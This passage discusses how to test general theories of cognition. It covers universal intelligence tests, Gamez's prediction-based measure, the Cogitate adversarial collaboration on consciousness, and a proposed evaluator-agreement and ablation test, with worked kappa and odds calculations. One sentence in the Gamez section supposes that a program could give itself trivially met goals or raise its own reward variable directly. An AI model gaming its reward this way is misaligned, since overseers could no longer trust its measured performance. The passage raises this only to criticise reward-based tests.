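Ordinary IQ tests aren't suitable. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that did relatively well on many of them, though nobody would have called it intelligent. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, suggest giving every system the same abstract task through an interface that suits it. To test whether systems can sort numbers, for instance, one might show them to a person on a screen, pass them to a program as a list, and give them to a deaf-blind person as raised shapes. The interface must not add information about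 the task or hide any. A system's score is the best one it achieves with any interface and speed:

$$U=\max_{\theta}\ \Upsilon(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the settings of the interface and $\Upsilon(\theta)$ for the score with those settings, given enough time.

Taking the maximum is fair to the system, but it means a low score is never final. Kate Allatt had locked-in syndrome, and people assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. A tester who hadn't thought of blinking would have given her a score of zero. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept that their procedure tends to underestimate intelligence, because there are always untried interfaces. Testing a general theory requires examples of systems that lack an ability as well as systems that have it, but these scores can only establish that an ability is present.

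Differences in speed cause similar trouble. The chimpanzee Ayumu can note the positions of nine digits on a screen in 60 milliseconds, too fast for most people to take in even one, while plants respond far more slowly than animals. An earlier version of the test starts fast and slows down if the system does badly. This takes a long time, during which the tester may accidentally train the system.

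The tester also has to know what reward the system will work for. A hungry pigeon will work for food, but it is hard to find a reward for a slime mould if food doesn't suit the task. Nobody knows how to reward Darwinian evolution. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe five levels of difficulty, and at the hardest the tester doesn't know where in the environment the system is. They consider it only a theoretical idea that one test could work for everything in the physical world within a reasonable time.

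Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also mention a prototype intelligence test that researchers gave to people and to some simple learning programs. The people didn't clearly do better than the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo take this as a sign that the test didn't measure intelligence properly, and suggest several reasons, such as the simplicity of its patterns. They are probably right, but they were judging the test by whether people scored higher, much as early experimenters checked thermometers against bodily sensation.

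Gamez, in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, thinks tests based on goals and rewards are a mistake. If two agents make the same plan for moving a heavy rock and only one is strong enough to carry it out, the strong one gets the reward but isn't more intelligent. A program could also give itself goals that it would reach without doing anything, or increase its own reward variable directly. Gamez proposes measuring how well a system predicts its own future internal states, including its sensory inputs. He compares the predicted probabilities $p_i$ with the actual ones $q_i$:

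$$\text{match}=1-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1. Suppose an agent in a maze has never turned left at a certain corner, so it gives "wall" and "empty square" equal probability, though there is always a wall. Its prediction scores about 0.46. Gamez admits that an agent can therefore score above zero by guessing, and he suggests subtracting this amount. The full measure adds up the scores for individual predictions and gives more credit for complex predictions than for simple ones. Gamez tried the measure on a simulated agent in mazes and could follow the agent's score as it learned.

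This measure doesn't depend on goals or strength, but the researcher has to decide which internal states count and which of them are predictions. For a brain, she could choose single neurons, groups of neurons or blood flow. Gamez acknowledges that this choice depends on the observer. His measure needs such a mapping before it can give a score, so it doesn't solve the problem of choosing one. His definition of *fluid* intelligence, the rate at which the predictive score rises, also depends on the choice of clock. Measured per second, the same program would have twice as much fluid intelligence on a computer that ran twice as fast.

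The choice of test can favour one theory over another. A test based on rewards tends to pick out systems that are good at trial and error, which favours Arjonilla García's theory, while a test based on prediction favours the free energy principle. A researcher comparing the two theories would do better to use several tests and start with the systems that do well on all of them.

### When opponents agree on an experiment

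Rival theorists could also agree on an experiment together and state beforehand what each side expects. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this approach under the name *adversarial collaboration*. The largest example tested two theories of consciousness, and the Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

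Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system affect each other as a whole, measured by a quantity called Φ. Its supporters expect the relevant activity to be at the back of the cortex. The other theory was the brain version of global workspace theory, which researchers compared with the inside of Claude. In this theory, frontal areas play an important part in making information widely available.

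Supporters of both theories helped to plan the experiment, and researchers who favoured neither carried it out. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, with magnetic sensors around the head or, in patients who already had them for medical reasons, with electrodes inside the skull. There were three main predictions:

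| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what the person sees? | At the back of the cortex | In frontal areas too | The type of image showed up in both, but the direction a face was turned didn't show up in frontal areas |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Some areas at the back stayed active as long as the image did. Frontal areas mostly lacked the second burst |
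| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back, but some synchrony between frontal and early visual areas |

Each theory got some predictions right and failed at least one that its supporters had considered important. Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised the lasting activity at the back of the brain and thought that sparse electrode coverage might explain the missing synchrony. Stanislas Dehaene, a supporter of the rival theory, pointed out that the experiment hadn't tested the mathematics of Φ, and suggested that people might not have paid attention to the moment when an image disappeared. In September 2023, a few months after the consortium first announced its results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information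 theory pseudoscience.

The collaboration was still useful. Each side had previously been able to cite experiments designed in its own laboratories, but now both had to explain the same failures, and everyone could see that the explanations came after the results.

Two features of this experiment on consciousness won't carry over easily to cognition. First, everyone agreed that the participants were conscious, whereas people who disagree about cognition often disagree about which systems have it. Second, the two theories made conflicting predictions about the same brain areas. The three-component theory and the free energy principle hardly conflict as they stand, so their supporters would first have to find a point on which they disagree.

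Tests of general theories of cognition would also benefit if both sides stated in advance how much a failure should count. Suppose supporters of the workspace theory had given the second burst a probability of 90 percent, and their opponents had given it 20 percent. Its absence would then have shifted the odds against the workspace theory by a factor of eight (0.8/0.1). If the supporters had thought beforehand that people might not notice the image disappearing, they could have said 60 percent, and the shift would have been only a factor of two. The theory would also have gained less support if the burst had occurred.

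### A test for the three-component theory

The following three-step test is a new proposal, not one from Arjonilla García or the other researchers, and nobody appears to have carried it out.

First, supporters of the theory publish rules for finding each component. For example, a part might count as a selector only if it acts on at least two alternatives the system has produced, it affects which of them the system keeps, and the system can still produce alternatives without it. By this rule, the ball-throwing robot that tries several speeds has a selector, and the one that corrects its error doesn't.

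Second, several evaluators apply the rules to the same systems without consulting each other. The systems should include some that most people expect to lack the components, such as thermostats and untrained networks. The evaluators should include critics of the theory, since people who learned the rules from the same supporter might make the same mistakes.

Suppose two evaluators examine 20 systems, and each finds all three components in ten of them and calls those ten cognitive:

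| | Second evaluator: cognitive | Second evaluator: not cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator: cognitive | 7 | 3 |
| First evaluator: not cognitive | 3 | 7 |

They agree on 14 systems, so the observed agreement is 0.7. But if they had each picked ten systems at random, they would still have agreed on about half. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.7-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.4$$

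where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. A value of 0.4 would be disappointing for rules that are supposed to identify every cognitive system. With only 20 systems it would also be very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from about 0 to 0.8. About 80 systems would narrow the range to between 0.2 and 0.6.

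The evaluators should also say where they found each component. If both find a selector in a brain but one locates it in attention and the other in memory, they haven't really agreed. The systems they disagree on would show the theory's supporters which rules to rewrite, but the supporters should then test the new rules on other systems.

Third, an experimenter disables one component in a system whose mapping the evaluators agree on. The theory needs to predict how much worse the system will perform, because most systems get worse when a component is disabled. For example, the experimenter could leave the generator alone and replace the selector with a random choice among the same alternatives. The system should then do only as well as those random choices allow, which she can calculate beforehand if she has a record of the rejected trials as well as the final answers.

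The selecting robot tried speeds of 3, 5 and 8 m/s, kept 5, then tried 4.4, 5.6 and 6.3 m/s and landed the ball within 0.1 metres of the target. Suppose it now keeps one of the first three speeds at random, varies it in the same proportions and again keeps one at random. The nine possible final speeds are equally likely, and the average miss is about 2.6 metres. If the robot missed by only half a metre on average, something else would be selecting the speeds. If it stopped throwing altogether, the experimenter would have damaged something besides the selector.

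Biologists have run a similar test on evolution. In the 1990s Travis Kibota and Michael Lynch repeatedly restarted populations of *E. coli* from a single randomly chosen colony, which largely removes natural selection, and the bacteria's average fitness declined. This confirms the mapping for evolution, but biologists already expected that result. Testing a trained network would be more informative because nobody knows whether it has a selector. Experimenters could also replace one part of the network with a random choice and leave the rest unchanged.

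Disabling a component that a system seems to have can only show whether the system uses it. To test the claim that *every* cognitive system has such components, both sides would need to choose a set of unfamiliar problems before the mapping starts and agree that any system that solves them is cognitive. If a system solved the problems and the evaluators found no selector in it, it would be a counterexample by a standard the theory's supporters had already accepted.

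### Does this test only the mapping?

A critic might object that such experiments never reach the theory, because its supporters can blame any failed prediction on their mapping rules.

This is partly right, and we can calculate how far. Suppose we think that if the theory is true, there is a 70 percent chance that the published rules are good. With good rules each prediction succeeds 90 percent of the time. With bad rules, or if the theory is false, it succeeds 30 percent of the time. Now five predictions in a row fail. The odds on the theory are multiplied by

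$$\frac{0.7\times0.1^5+0.3\times0.7^5}{0.7^5}\approx0.3$$

Tests that rely on one set of rules can lower a theory's odds only so far. Five failures make it almost certain that either the theory is false or the rules are bad, but they don't show which. Even a hundred failures couldn't reduce the theory's odds to less than 0.3 times their starting value, because the rules had a 0.3 chance of being bad to begin with.

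But the odds have still fallen by more than two thirds. If the supporters publish a second set of rules that looks as promising as the first, and its predictions also fail, the odds fall to about 9 percent of their original value. After a third such failure, they are below 3 percent. If the supporters admitted from the start that their rules were probably bad, a failure would lower the odds less, but a success would also raise them less.
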